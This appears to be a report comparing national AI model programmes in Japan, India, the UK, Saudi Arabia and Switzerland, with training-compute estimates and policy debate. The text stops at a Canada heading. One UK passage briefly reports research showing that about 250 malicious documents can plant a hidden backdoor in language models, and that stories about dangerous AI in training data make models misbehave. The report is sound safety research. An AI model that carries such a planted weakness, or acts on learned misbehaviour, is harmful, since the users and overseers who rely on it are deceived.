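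### Noetra, the trillion-yen plan

In December 2025, Jiji Press's *Japan Eyes 1-T.-Yen Aid for Domestic AI Development* reported a government plan to spend about 1 trillion yen over five years on a new AI company. The initial target was a model with about a trillion parameters. The company, Noetra, began full-scale development in July 2026. Its 44 investors include SoftBank, Sony, NEC and Honda, according to Telecompaper's *Sony, SoftBank, NEC and Honda back Japanese multimodal AI model project*. SoftBank and Preferred Networks, two of the teams that had been training separate models, are supplying engineers, and AIST coordinates the work with outside research institutions.

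The economy ministry approved 387.3 billion yen, about $2.4 billion, for the fiscal year to March 2027. That first year's funding alone is nearly seven times the estimated budget of South Korea's competition. *Japan launches US$6.2 billion AI initiative as SoftBank consortium targets physical AI* (Chen, 2026) reports that further payments depend on progress, so the full trillion yen, about $6.2 billion, is a maximum.

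Noetra's model will handle images and sound as well as text, and the ministry wants it to control robots and factory equipment. The project is not trying to copy the leading American chatbots. 台灣產經新聞網's *日本44家巨頭結盟共組「Noetra」，斥資兆圓打造國家級AI平台，確立技術主權！* (2026) reports that Noetra plans a first basic model in fiscal 2026, further abilities in later versions, and a system that can predict events in the physical world by 2030. Noetra does not seem to have released a model by early December 2026, but its first deadline is the end of March 2027.

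The plan includes about 27,500 of Nvidia's new Rubin chips (Hsiao, 2026, *Japan steps up sovereign AI ambitions as Noetra launches multimodal AI project*). They are due to be running in Sakai, near Osaka, by 2028. The five-year budget looks sufficient. Mistral borrowed $60,000 per chip for its Blackwell order, and at that price 27,500 chips would cost $1.7 billion. At twice that price, they would take about half of the budget.

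If a Rubin chip were only as fast as a B200, the whole cluster could perform 7.7e25 to 1.3e26 FLOP in 60 days at 24 to 40 percent utilisation. That is 33 to 55 times the compute of Japan's largest run so far. The true figure is probably higher, because Rubin is a newer generation. The estimated range is still well below the 5e26 FLOP that Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4.

Training a trillion-parameter model would require only a fraction of this. If it were a mixture of experts with 50 billion active parameters, trained on 20 trillion tokens, it would take 6e24 FLOP, which the cluster could supply in less than five days at the lower utilisation. Noetra's first model is due well before the Sakai chips arrive, so the company will need to train it on other hardware. If Noetra could use SoftBank's 4,000 Blackwell chips for two months, the model could be roughly on the scale of Mistral Large 4.

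## What has India trained from scratch?

India's largest well-documented training run produced Sarvam 105B, which the Bengaluru startup Sarvam AI announced in February 2026. The run used about 7.4e23 FLOP, which is about a third of the compute used for Japan's LLM-jp-4 33B and a sixteenth of the best estimate for Mistral Large 4. The Indian government has set aside enough computing power for much larger runs.

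### The IndiaAI Mission

India's cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024 with a budget of ₹10,371.92 crore, according to PMIndia's *Cabinet approves ambitious IndiaAI mission to strengthen the AI innovation ecosystem*. A crore is 10 million, so the budget is about 104 billion rupees, or $1.1 billion, over five years. A white paper by Jain and Thakur for the government's principal scientific adviser puts the computing share at ₹4,563 crore.

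The government has spent the money slowly. Takshashila Institution's *India AI Mission* (2026) reports that it spent only ₹19 crore in the first year. The government then budgeted ₹2,000 crore for the year to March 2026, cut that to ₹800 crore, and set aside ₹1,000 crore for the following year. The personal site veda.ng, citing an answer to Parliament, reports that the agency running the mission had received ₹401 crore, or 3.9 percent of the five-year budget, by 9 February 2026.

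That agency, IndiaAI, mostly rents chips instead of buying them. It asks private cloud companies to quote an hourly price for each type of chip. The lowest bidder sets the price, and other companies can join the pool if they match it. The pool had 34,333 chips in May 2025, according to PIB's *India's Common Compute Capacity Crosses 34,000 GPUs* (2025), and 38,231 by March 2026.

The size of the pool is a poor guide to how large a model India could train, because the pool combines H100s with much weaker chips and is spread across many companies' data centres. Many of the chips were also idle. veda.ng cites an Economic Times report that suppliers had committed 33,099 chips, IndiaAI had assigned 12,638 of them, and users were running 7,418. Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026) reports that by October 2026 the suppliers were likely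 to offer capacity to foreign firms.

The chips are cheap for those who get them. In January 2025 the lowest six-month bid for the H100 SXM, the fastest version of the H100, was ₹139 an hour, compared with a market price of about ₹400, according to *Union Minister of Electronics & IT, Railways and I&B announces major initiatives* (2025), from the electronics and IT ministry (MeitY). The mission pays up to 40 percent of the bill, which can lower the price to ₹83, or about 90 US cents. Ministers usually quote a subsidised price of about ₹65 an hour, but that is too low for an H100 SXM.

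### How the government chose developers

The ministry invited proposals for Indian models in January 2025 and received 506 by the end of April. It assessed each team's experience, technical approach, data, timetable and finances. It chose Sarvam in April, three more startups in May and another eight developers in September. By August 2026 the government was backing 20 proposals, 12 for large models and 8 for small ones, according to ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026). India pays developers in stages as they reach agreed milestones but, unlike South Korea, does not eliminate the weakest at fixed intervals.

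The state receives shares and the use of the models in return for its support. IndiaAI's *Information webinar on call for proposals for India's foundation AI models* describes grants or computing credits first, then investment in exchange for equity. Developers can sell their models, but the government keeps "full autonomy to use it for public good", senior ministry official Abhishek Singh said in Outlook Business' *Govt Will Have Full Autonomy To Use Models Backed By IndiaAI Mission*.

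### Sarvam 105B

Sarvam 105B is a mixture-of-experts model with about 106 billion parameters. Its model card, Sarvam AI's *sarvam-105b-fp8*, lists 10.3 billion active parameters, and Sarvam AI's *Open-Sourcing Sarvam 30B and 105B* reports 12 trillion pretraining tokens. At six operations per active parameter per token, training took an estimated 7.4e23 FLOP. Sarvam also trained a smaller model, Sarvam 30B, with 2.4 billion active parameters on 16 trillion tokens, which comes to 2.3e23 FLOP by the same formula. It trained both models from scratch in India on chips provided by the IndiaAI Mission.

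The two Sarvam models together needed only 4 to 6 percent of the chip-hours allotted to the company, so estimating their training compute from the full allotment would give far too high a figure. The mission allotted Sarvam 4,096 H100s for six months, according to press reports that veda.ng cites. At 24 to 40 percent utilisation, those 17.9 million chip-hours would have been enough for between 1.5e25 and 2.6e25 operations, more than the best estimate for Mistral Large 4.

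The allotment was for six months, and Sarvam does not seem to have published how long either run lasted. The chips may have arrived in stages, since some of the mission's suppliers had yet to install theirs in June 2025, according to Outlook Business' *Over 17,000 GPUs successfully installed Under Govt's IndiaAI Mission*. Sarvam also needed computing time for experiments, synthetic text, reinforcement learning and its speech models. These uses could easily have taken more computing time than the final runs, but they are unlikely to have taken up all the remaining time. Sarvam probably left part of the allotment unused or spent it on models it has not released.

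### Who paid for Sarvam's chips

The reported bill for the 4,096 chips was ₹246.71 crore, or ₹138 per chip-hour, almost exactly the government's tender price. It is unclear how much of this the state paid. Reports cited by veda.ng put the subsidy at ₹98.68 crore, 40 percent of the bill. But PIB's *Sarvam AI Powering a Made-in-India AI Revolution* (2026) describes the full ₹246.72 crore as financial and computing support, and Inc42's *Govt To Offer 100% Compute Subsidy To Sarvam, Others For Foundational Models* reports that model developers would get all their computing free.

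The government's expected stake in Sarvam fits the larger figure, ₹246.71 crore, better. In return for government support, Sarvam issued debentures, a form of debt, that must convert into shares. Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam Under IndiaAI Mission Support* reports that the state would get 1 to 2 percent of the company in a funding round that valued it at $1.5 billion. At that valuation, ₹98.68 crore would buy about 0.7 percent and ₹246.71 crore about 1.7 percent. The state may therefore have financed the whole bill, although it could also have paid the smaller amount and received its shares at a discount.

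Sarvam no longer depends mainly on public money. It raised $345 million in 2026 (Das, 2026, *Sarvam Secures 87% of Indic AI Funding in 2026, Tracxn Reports*), about thirteen times the reported cost of the chips.

### From Mistral's weights to its own

Sarvam made its previous large model, Sarvam-M, by fine-tuning the open-weight model Mistral Small. It released the model in May 2025, a month after the government chose the company to build a sovereign Indian model. Sarvam-M has about 24 billion parameters, but Mistral did the pretraining, so very little of the training compute can count as Indian. Sarvam could therefore be criticized for adapting a foreign model instead of building its own. According to Build Fast with AI's *Sarvam-105B*, critics took notice of the new model because it was trained from scratch.

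Sarvam 105B is also a better model. Artificial Analysis' *Sarvam 105B and Sarvam 30B* (2026) gives it 18 points on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, compared with 12 for Sarvam 30B and 8 for Sarvam-M. Four months later, South Korea's Motif 3 scored 47 with only about a third more training compute.

A newer Sarvam model may have taken slightly more compute than Sarvam 105B. In July 2026 the company launched a developer platform that included a 70-billion-parameter model trained on 2 trillion tokens, according to ANI's *Sarvam AI Launches Epoch Builder for India-Centric AI Models* (2026). The run used 8.4e23 FLOP if Sarvam trained the model from scratch and all its parameters are active, but neither condition is certain.

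In late July, Sarvam's co-founder Pratyush Kumar said that the company would have a model with more than a trillion parameters within six months (Kanchwala, *Sarvam Bets Big On India's AI Future With Trillion-Parameter Model*). Training it might take about 6e24 FLOP, eight times as much as Sarvam 105B and about the same as the hypothetical trillion-parameter model for Japan's Noetra. An allotment like Sarvam's first one would be more than enough for this run. The model does not seem to have come out by early December 2026.

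### BharatGen and the other developers

BharatGen is a consortium of universities led by the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay. AI Tech Connect puts its allocation at ₹988.6 crore, four times the full cost of Sarvam's chips. Its first text model, Param-1, has 2.9 billion parameters and was trained mainly on English and Hindi. Training it would take 1.7e22 FLOP per trillion tokens, so BharatGen would have needed 43 trillion tokens to match Sarvam 105B's training compute. The consortium has since released BharatGen v1, which covers 22 languages, and models for speech and documents.

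| Developer | Model | Status | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarvam AI | Sarvam 105B | Open weights | 7.4e23 |
| Sarvam AI | Sarvam 30B | Open weights | 2.3e23 |
| Sarvam AI | More than a trillion parameters | Announced | Unknown |
| BharatGen | Param-1, 2.9 billion parameters | Released | 1.7e22 per trillion tokens |
| Gnani AI | Inya VoiceOS, a speech model | Launched | Unknown |
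| Tech Mahindra | Project Indus, 8 billion parameters | Launched | 4.8e22 per trillion tokens |
| Soket AI | EKA, 120 billion parameters | Announced | Unknown |
| Gan AI | Speech model, 70 billion parameters | Announced | Unknown |

The statuses in the table come mostly from Jain and Thakur, who also describe Vaidya 2.0, a medical reasoning model that the company Fractal launched in February 2026. It is unclear whether Vaidya or Tech Mahindra's Project Indus was trained from scratch. Avataar AI and Zenteiq also received subsidised computing, but it is unclear whether either has released a large model.

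The subsidies promised to these developers could pay for much more training than they have documented. Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan's *India Wants AI Champions, Where is Its AI Industry?* cites an analysis by the news site ThePrint of approvals up to 8 October 2026. Foundation-model developers accounted for ₹1,058 crore of the ₹1,275 crore in committed computing subsidies, or 83 percent. If the state paid the full price of ₹139 per H100-hour, that money would buy about 76 million hours, enough for 6.5e25 to 1.1e26 FLOP. If it paid only 40 percent, the same money would support two and a half times as much. These are commitments rather than completed work, so runs larger than those documented may be under way.

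Official figures do not show clearly how much computing time developers have used. In mid-2026 ministers said the mission had approved 9.3 million GPU-hours for 237 projects, but Sarvam alone was reportedly allotted about twice that. The total may exclude the model developers, or it may count a server with several chips as one unit.

### Many languages, little text

India's constitution lists 22 official "scheduled" languages, many with little digital text. Japan's NII could collect about 700 billion tokens in one language, but an Indian developer has to divide its effort among many, and the smallest may have too little text for a model to learn much from.

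Sarvam concentrated on the 10 most widely spoken Indian languages during pretraining. It says they received a substantial part of the training budget but does not give a percentage. The rest of the text included code, mathematics and general web pages, from which a model can learn skills that carry over to other languages.

The 22 languages use 12 scripts, and Indians often type their own language in Latin letters when they send messages, so a model has to recognise the same word in two forms. Foreign tokenizers also tend to break Indian words, like Korean ones, into many small pieces, which makes training more expensive. Sarvam designed its own tokenizer to reduce this cost and reports the largest savings for languages with little text, such as Odia, Santali and Manipuri.

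Developers can fill some of the gap with artificial text. They can machine-translate English documents or have an existing model write new passages or answer questions in the target language. Sarvam says it invested heavily in synthetic data for every category of its pretraining text, including the multilingual part, but it has not said how much of the text was synthetic or how much was translated. These methods can teach a model grammar and school subjects, but translating an American article adds no knowledge of Odisha. Translation also introduces errors into the training text, and these are likely to be most common in the languages for which the translation system had the least training data.

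Sarvam's main language test has a similar weakness. The company translated 110 English prompts into all 22 languages, in both native and Latin script, and used Google's Gemini 3 to choose between pairs of answers. Sarvam 105B won about 90 percent of the comparisons. This is good evidence that it writes fluently in Indian languages, at least as judged by Gemini, but weaker evidence of local knowledge, because the questions were originally written in English.

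Sahdev (2026) argues in *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half* that the government should fund language data instead of chips. He points out that computing gets cheaper every year without Indian help, but no foreign company has the same reason to record India's languages. He is persuasive about data, which would remain useful whoever trained the models, but he gives too little weight to the experience engineers gain from large training runs, which cheaper chips do not provide.

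### Should India build models or applications?

Supporters of Indian models mainly worry about dependence on foreign ones. Vivek Raghavan, Sarvam's other co-founder, warned in November 2026 that foreign models could turn India into a "digital colony" (Business Standard, *Foreign AI models can turn India into a digital colony*, 2026). Jain and Thakur add that a bias in a foreign model can spread to every application built on it.

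Bordoloi (2026) argues in *Sarvam AI Offers Chinese Models* that India does not need to copy OpenAI or DeepSeek, because the race already has too many competitors and is too expensive and fast-moving for a newcomer to catch up. He would rather India repeat its success with the internet, when it built a large services industry on technology invented elsewhere. Pahwa, who builds AI agents, wants the mission to fund a shared system for public services that could run on any company's model. His example is UPI, India's public payments network.

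The government has not fully taken either side. Ashwini Vaishnaw, the minister responsible for the mission, said in January 2026 that smaller models could meet many practical needs, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *When India's AI Ambitions Met Fiscal Reality*. His ministry still funds large ones. Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan accept building models as a legitimate priority but object to how little is left for everyone else. According to ThePrint's analysis, researchers and students received 0.8 percent of the computing subsidies.

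The dispute intensified on 16 November, when Sarvam launched Token Factory, a service that runs open-weight models on Indian servers. Six of its eight models were Chinese and only one was Sarvam's own. Critics objected that a company with public support was promoting foreign models. Bordoloi defended the service as a way for Sarvam to earn money while it worked on better models.

Token Factory strengthens the case for building applications on foreign models, at least for now. Sarvam had a strong incentive to promote its own model but still judged that customers would want Chinese ones. Running them in India also keeps customers' data in the country. But the Chinese developers could stop publishing new models, and India would then need people who know how to train a replacement. Sarvam 105B is the best public evidence that India has such people.

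## Has the United Kingdom trained a national model?

No British developer seems to have documented a from-scratch language model as large as India's Sarvam 105B. Google DeepMind is based in London and takes part in some of the world's largest training runs, but it belongs to an American company. The British state paid for Isambard-AI, a supercomputer that could train a model on the scale of the Emirati K2-V2 in about two months, but has divided the machine among roughly a thousand projects.

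### Is Google DeepMind British?

Google bought DeepMind, then a London startup, in 2014. DeepMind now develops Gemini, Google's main family of models. Whether Gemini counts as British depends on the rule used to assign models to countries, and the choice of rule also affects how other countries' models are classified.

| A run belongs to the country where... | Gemini | Effect on other models |
|---|---|---|
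| the researchers work | Partly British | The Emirati K2 models become partly American and French |
| the chips are | Probably mostly American | Jais 2, trained in California, becomes American |
| the investors are | American | Mistral's models become partly American |
| the developer's controlling owner or management is | American | Mistral stays French, K2 and Jais stay Emirati |

The last rule, control, best fits the purpose of a national model. If foreign models become unavailable, a country's access depends on who can decide to start a training run and who may use the result. Google can decide both for Gemini, and it answers to the US government, so DeepMind's runs count as American in every comparison that follows. Epoch AI's 2025 list of models above 1e25 FLOP seems to follow the same rule, since it has no British entries.

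The British government is less strict when it celebrates national achievements. *Backing British AI Startups*, the website of its UK Sovereign AI Fund, lists AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, as "built here". That is a fair description of where people did the work. DeepMind also trains researchers who later start British companies, which benefits the country even if Google controls the models.

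### Isambard-AI and Dawn

The government's two AI supercomputers form the first stage of its AI Research Resource. *Isambard-AI* (McIntosh-Smith, Alam and Woods, 2024) describes the larger one, at the University of Bristol. It has 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips, each combining a Grace processor with an H100 GPU. Bristol first proposed 3,000 chips, but the government asked for as many as the site's 5 megawatts of power could support. Dawn, at the University of Cambridge, has about 1,000 Intel GPUs.

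The first stage cost £250 million, according to *The AI Research Resource and the UK’s compute needs* (Salmon, 2026). Isambard-AI accounted for £225 million (about $300 million) of public money.

Isambard-AI's advertised speed of 21 exaFLOP/s (2.1e19 operations per second) overstates what it can do in most training runs. That is 3.9e15 FLOP/s per chip, which an H100 can reach only at 8-bit precision with half the numbers set to zero. In ordinary 16-bit arithmetic, the whole machine peaks at about 5.4e18 FLOP/s, a quarter of the advertised figure. The University of Bristol gives a combined speed of 23 exaFLOP/s for Isambard-AI and Dawn, so Dawn is about a tenth as fast as Isambard-AI if both figures use the same measure.

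Researchers and companies use Isambard-AI free of charge. *Why Did Britain Spend $300 Million on a Single Computer?* (Olson, 2026) reports that a committee of UK Research and Innovation, the public research funder, decides who gets access. About three quarters of the computing time goes to academic research, and the rest goes to companies, mostly small and medium-sized ones. The machine runs at more than 90 percent of capacity.

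By its first anniversary in July 2026, Isambard-AI had served around 1,000 projects and more than 4,000 users, according to the University of Bristol's *Stories from a sovereign AI supercomputer*. Running all its chips for a full year provides 48 million GPU-hours. Split equally, that would give each project 48,000 GPU-hours, or about nine hours on the whole machine.

### What could Isambard-AI train in 60 days?

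If one project had every Isambard-AI chip for 60 days, it could use 7.8 million GPU-hours. At 24 to 40 percent utilisation, that would be 6.7e24 to 1.1e25 FLOP. The lower figure is slightly more than K2-V2's training took, and the higher one is close to the best estimate for Mistral Large 4. Isambard-AI has 1.7 times as many chips as MBZUAI used for K2-V2, and each chip does arithmetic at the same speed.

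Simon McIntosh-Smith, who directs the centre that runs Isambard-AI, says in eeNews Europe's *UK switches on its AI supercomputer* that the machine could train "the latest big models" with a trillion parameters in two or three weeks. It could perform between 1.6e24 and 3.9e24 FLOP in that time. If all trillion parameters were active, that would be enough to train on at most 650 billion tokens, far too few for a good model of that size. But a mixture-of-experts model like Mistral Large 4, with 49 billion active parameters, could train on 5 to 13 trillion tokens. SK Telecom used 8.5 trillion for A.X K2, so the claim is reasonable for a model of that kind, though not for a frontier run. Isambard-AI would need between seven and twelve years to match the 5e26 FLOP that Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4.

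Nobody seems to have published the size of the largest run completed on the machine. The largest known allocation, to the medical AI company Prima Mente, is 1 million GPU-hours, about an eighth of the 60-day total.

| Use of Isambard-AI | GPU-hours | FLOP at 24% | FLOP at 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole machine for 60 days | 7.8 million | 6.7e24 | 1.1e25 |
| Prima Mente's allocation | 1 million | 8.6e23 | 1.4e24 |
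| UK-LLM, a university project | More than 500,000 | 4.3e23 | 7.1e23 |
| Cosine's allocation | 500,000 | 4.3e23 | 7.1e23 |

Prima Mente's Pleiades 2 learns from biological data rather than ordinary text and is meant to identify different types of Alzheimer's disease. The University of Bristol says it has 100 billion parameters and 80 trillion training tokens. Training at that scale with all parameters active would require 4.8e25 FLOP, or 13 million GPU-hours even at the chips' full 16-bit speed. The allocation of GPU-hours would cover 80 trillion tokens only if about 2 to 3 billion parameters were active at a time. Alternatively, 80 trillion may be the size of the whole dataset, or Prima Mente may have used other chips as well. The allocation is therefore a safer guide to the size of the run than the token count.

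### British language models

UK-LLM, led by University College London, is the main academic effort. It makes models for English, Welsh, Irish, Scottish Gaelic and Cornish. The University of Bristol describes the models as built from scratch. The team has released two earlier models, according to *UK unveils Sovereign AI collaboration designed for its languages and public services*, and has studied how machine-translated text can improve pretraining. That method matters for languages like Cornish, which have very little text.

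The sizes of UK-LLM's newest models are unclear. If the team had spent 500,000 GPU-hours on a single run, it would have used at most about as much compute as Sarvam 105B. It probably used much less for any one model, because it spent many of those hours studying how much language models generalise from their training text and how much they memorise.

The most ambitious project is Lumen Sovereign, a planned model from the startup Cosine. Cosine's *The Sovereign Frontier Model* describes a model with a trillion parameters, 49.2 billion of them active, almost the same as Mistral Large 4. Constantin (2026) reports in *Cosine rallies UK giants to build a sovereign AI model* that BT, HSBC, Lloyds, BAE Systems and other large companies have signed memoranda of understanding to help design it. These memoranda show interest but do not commit the companies to buy anything.

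Cosine's computing allocation looks small for a trillion-parameter model. Startups Magazine puts it at 500,000 GPU-hours on Isambard-AI, and City AM's *Britain's first sovereign AI model secures blue-chip backing* reports that Cosine will do all the training there. The allocation is enough to train on roughly 1.5 to 2.4 trillion tokens, compared with the 20 trillion or more that Mistral probably used for Large 4. Unless Cosine gets more computing time, it cannot train a competitive model of that size from scratch.

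Cosine's own schedule lists "expert-expansion" continued pretraining as the main stage, which means adding experts to an existing model and training it further. But FinTech Global's *Cosine builds UK’s first sovereign frontier AI model* reports that Cosine will build the model from scratch. Both descriptions could be right if Cosine first trained a smaller model of its own and then enlarged it, as LG did for K-EXAONE 2.0. However, Cosine does not seem to have named the starting model. The model card *Lumen Outpost* describes Cosine's earlier model of that name as a fine-tuned version of Kimi-K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot. If Lumen Sovereign also has a foreign base, only the added training, perhaps 4e23 to 7e23 FLOP, counts as British.

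Cosine was still training the model in early December 2026, Olson reports, and planned to offer it to customers early in 2027.

Smaller British companies are also releasing models. Literal Labs in Newcastle used Isambard-AI to make Whittle 9B, a version of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 that takes up only 2 gigabytes, according to Business Matters' *Newcastle AI lab Literal Labs shrinks Alibaba model to 2GB with Whittle* (2026). Because Whittle adapts an existing model, Alibaba did most of the training. Flower Labs, a Cambridge spinout, launched a model called Endeavour in September, according to Tech.eu's *Cambridge University spinout launches AI model "competitive" with OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). It is unclear how large Endeavour is or whether Flower Labs trained it from scratch.

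Ineffable Intelligence is a London company led by David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on the Go-playing program AlphaGo. Silver wants to build systems that learn through reinforcement learning, and the company is not building a language model. It chose Google's cloud to develop its systems, according to Adshead (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power*.

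### The Sovereign AI Unit

The government's Sovereign AI Unit is a £500 million venture fund that buys shares in British startups, usually for £1 million to £10 million. It also offers them up to 1 million GPU-hours, fast-track visas, and access to public datasets. Its priorities are computing infrastructure, foundation models (large general-purpose models), health, scientific discovery, and AI safety and assurance. For foundation models, it looks for new designs and training methods that do not need a giant technology company's budget.

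The fund had backed eleven companies by mid-September 2026, according to The Datatech Times' *UK Sovereign AI Unit backs eleven companies with £500m mandate* (2026). At least three more announcements followed in November:

- Potential Sciences, which uses AI to design medicines, received money and computing time.
- Fractile, which designs AI chips in Bristol and London, received an investment alongside one from the state-owned British Business Bank.
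- Agon, which makes autonomous defence systems, received money from the fund and from the National Security Strategic Investment Fund.

Few of the companies known to have received support are building general-purpose language models. One exception is Cosine, which the University of Bristol's *UK Sovereign AI* lists among the companies selected. Callosum, for example, which raised $100 million in August from the fund and other investors, makes software that spreads AI work across different types of chip (Dina, 2026, *Callosum raises $100m to make AI workloads cheaper*).

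Each investment is too small to pay for a flagship model. Mistral borrowed $60,000 per chip for its Blackwell order. At that rate, £10 million would buy about 220 chips, while Mistral trained Large 4 on 3,800. The whole £500 million fund would buy about 11,000, nearly three times as many as Mistral used, but only if the government spent it all on one cluster.

### Why not a national flagship?

The fund partly answers this on its website, arguing that Britain "does not need to build every model" and can instead set the conditions for trusting them. Both Conservative and Labour governments have followed this policy. The Conservatives announced the Isambard-AI supercomputer shortly before hosting an international AI safety summit in November 2023, and made safety research one of the supercomputer's priorities. Labour kept the supercomputer and added the fund after taking office.

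Safety research also needs much less compute than competing with Google. The government's AI Security Institute, working with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, used Isambard-AI to show that about 250 malicious training documents could plant a hidden weakness in language models of many sizes. Geodesic Research, working with the AI Security Institute, trained models from scratch and found that stories about dangerous AI in the training data make a model behave badly. OpenAI has since used Geodesic's data in its own experiments.

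Cost is the other common argument. The think tank Chatham House judges fully homegrown AI economically and practically unrealistic for Britain. This is convincing for frontier models and for chips, since Isambard-AI itself runs on Nvidia hardware, but less so for a model the size of K2-V2, which Isambard-AI could train in 60 days.

The greater loss from such a run would be the research it displaced. Sixty days is a sixth of the machine's year and about two-thirds of the time that companies receive. Every call for applications so far has been oversubscribed. Salmon also cites a government-commissioned estimate that public spending on AI computing returns £6 for every £1, although this does not show whether a flagship model would return more or less.

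### The case for building one

In June 2026, the White House briefly barred foreigners from using two of Anthropic's advanced models, which gave supporters of a British model their best example of the risk of relying on foreign ones. Cosine says a domestic model would also protect customers from price rises and could run on machines with no internet connection, which some defence work requires. Olson adds that a British bank would have some say in what the model learned to do.

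Pressure for a larger programme grew in the autumn. In an open letter, technology executives asked the government for £20 billion for sovereign AI, forty times the size of the existing fund (Woollacott, 2026, *UK tech execs call for £20 billion investment in sovereign AI*). The Council for Science and Technology, which advises the government, warned that Britain could become merely a "high-value AI customer" (Daws, 2026, *Council for Science and Technology urges UK AI sovereignty plan*). Both groups wanted more British control over AI, which could but need not include a flagship model.

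A bank can already protect itself against a sudden loss of access by running a Chinese or French open-weight model on its own servers, which costs much less than training a national flagship model. The better argument for a flagship, as in India, is that the country needs people who know how to train a large model. DeepMind has many of them, but Google decides what they work on. A single large training run on Isambard-AI would give a British-controlled team the same kind of practice, which investments in chip designers and medical startups do not provide.

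## Which other countries have trained large models?

Outside the six countries covered so far, the largest well-documented training run produced Apertus, which two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released in September 2025. Training it took 6.7e24 FLOP, about the same as the Emirati K2-V2 and a little over half the best estimate for Mistral Large 4. Aramco, the Saudi state oil company, may have used more for its Metabrain model, but it has published little about the training, and the true figure could be several times lower than the usual estimate. Canada's Cohere, which secured a large government investment in October 2026, has probably trained at a similar scale to Apertus.

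### Saudi Arabia: what the Metabrain estimate rests on

Aramco announced Metabrain in March 2024 at Leap, a technology conference in Riyadh, and said the model had 250 billion parameters and was trained on 7 trillion tokens. Epoch AI estimates from those two figures alone that training took 1.1e25 FLOP (six times their product is 1.05e25). That is nearly three times the compute used for Falcon 180B, which the UAE had released six months earlier.

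The token count for Aramco's model is doubtful. Middle East AI News' *World's largest industrial LLM revealed!* reports 7 trillion tokens of public and internal data, but AGBI's *Aramco launches world’s first industrial AI model* (2024) reports 7 trillion "data points" gathered over the company's 90-year history. Data points could be sensor readings from oil wells, which have no standard conversion into tokens. If the unit was tokens, most of them probably came from public text, because one company is unlikely to own twice as much text as Falcon 180B was trained on.

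The parameter count is also uncertain. In a 2025 speech published by Oil Review Middle East, Aramco said that Metabrain was serving the business with a 70-billion-parameter model. Training a model of that size on 7 trillion tokens would take 2.9e24 FLOP. Aramco may have trained the larger model first and then switched to one that was cheaper to run. Or it may have adapted an open model, since Meta had published Llama models of that size. Aramco says it develops its own models with its own data, but this does not rule out adapting an open one.

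Engineers told Fortune (2024) that they would start using an even larger version, with a trillion parameters, that year, but Middle East AI News (2025) reports that it was still in development at the time of the next Leap conference.

Aramco built Metabrain for its own work, such as predicting oil output and drilling speeds, so outsiders cannot check the model's size by counting its parameters, as they can with A.X K2. Epoch AI marks the estimate of its training compute, 1.1e25 FLOP, as low-precision, but the figure looks closer to an upper limit than a central estimate. It is much weaker evidence of a large national training run than the estimates for Mistral's models.

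HUMAIN, Saudi Arabia's newer AI company, belongs to the Public Investment Fund, the country's sovereign wealth fund. In August 2025 it launched an Arabic chatbot that used ALLaM 34B, a model with 34 billion parameters. If all the parameters are active, training takes 2.0e23 FLOP per trillion tokens, so the model would have needed about 50 trillion tokens to match Metabrain's estimated training compute.

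HUMAIN's hardware plans are much larger. Nvidia's chief executive said in May 2025 that the company would receive 18,000 Blackwell chips, according to JPT, an oil-industry magazine. At 24 to 40 percent utilisation, that many B200s could perform 5.0e25 to 8.4e25 operations in 60 days. As in the UAE, a large chip order does not mean that the buyer will use the chips to train its own models.

### Switzerland: the best-documented academic run

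EPFL and ETH Zurich, Switzerland's two federal technical universities, developed Apertus with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS). The larger of its two versions has 70 billion parameters, all active for every token. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) report in *Apertus* that they trained it on 15 trillion tokens using 6.74e24 FLOP. The formula of six operations per parameter per token gives 6.3e24, about 7 percent less, probably because it leaves out the attention computation between tokens. K2-V2 has the same number of parameters and was trained on almost the same number of tokens, so the two runs used about the same amount of compute.

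The developers used between 2,048 and 4,096 of Nvidia's GH200 chips, the type in Britain's Isambard-AI. With 4,096 chips, each processed 723 tokens per second. At that speed, the whole run would take 59 days without interruption, at 33 percent utilisation of the chips' 16-bit peak. Hernández-Cano and colleagues estimate that 90 days is realistic with overheads, which lowers utilisation to 21 percent, close to SK Telecom's 24 percent by the same measure. The main run used about 6 million GPU-hours, not counting failures, downtime and early performance problems.

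The Swiss team was stricter about training text than most developers. Website owners can use a file called robots.txt to tell AI companies not to collect their pages. The team checked these instructions in January 2025 and applied them even to text that others had collected years earlier. The training text covered 1,811 languages, and about 40 percent of it was in languages other than English. The project still used a foreign model, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, as the basis for a classifier that screened its post-training examples.

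### How a shared supercomputer trained one model for three months

Apertus was trained on Alps, a public supercomputer with 10,752 GH200 chips that also serves climate researchers, weather forecasters and other scientists. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli et al., 2026) describes how CSCS adapted it. Software divides Alps into separate virtual clusters, and engineers can move servers from one to another without changing the hardware. The cluster for AI research had about 1,500 servers with four chips each, more than half of the machine's GH200s. CSCS temporarily enlarged it so that the Apertus team could meet its release deadlines.

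Supercomputers normally run jobs from a queue and stop each one after a fixed time. CSCS raised the limit to 48 hours, but a three-month run still needed at least 45 jobs in a row. Each job queued the next one after starting properly, then saved the model and stopped a few minutes before its time ran out.

The developers also saved the model every 250 training steps, or about every 24 minutes on 4,096 chips, because they expected a failure every few hours. CSCS kept spare servers so that a broken one would not delay the run.

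Sharing the machine caused problems for both the Apertus team and other users. Other users' work slowed the shared storage system, so training speed varied until CSCS moved the data to faster storage. When the Apertus team converted its text into tokens, it slowed the storage for everyone else. Checking websites' robots.txt files produced so much traffic that it resembled a cyberattack and triggered alerts from internet providers. If the providers had blocked CSCS's addresses, unrelated scientific projects would have lost access to outside services.

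The run used 4,096 chips for 90 days, which is only 9 percent of the GH200 time that Alps can provide in a year. If CSCS had devoted every GH200 to one model for 90 days at the same efficiency, the run could have used 1.8e25 FLOP, 1.5 times the best estimate for Mistral Large 4. The actual total would be somewhat lower, because efficiency had already fallen to about 80 percent at 4,096 chips. As with Isambard-AI, the greater obstacle is the other research that such a run would displace.

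### Canada: Cohere's models and the government's stake

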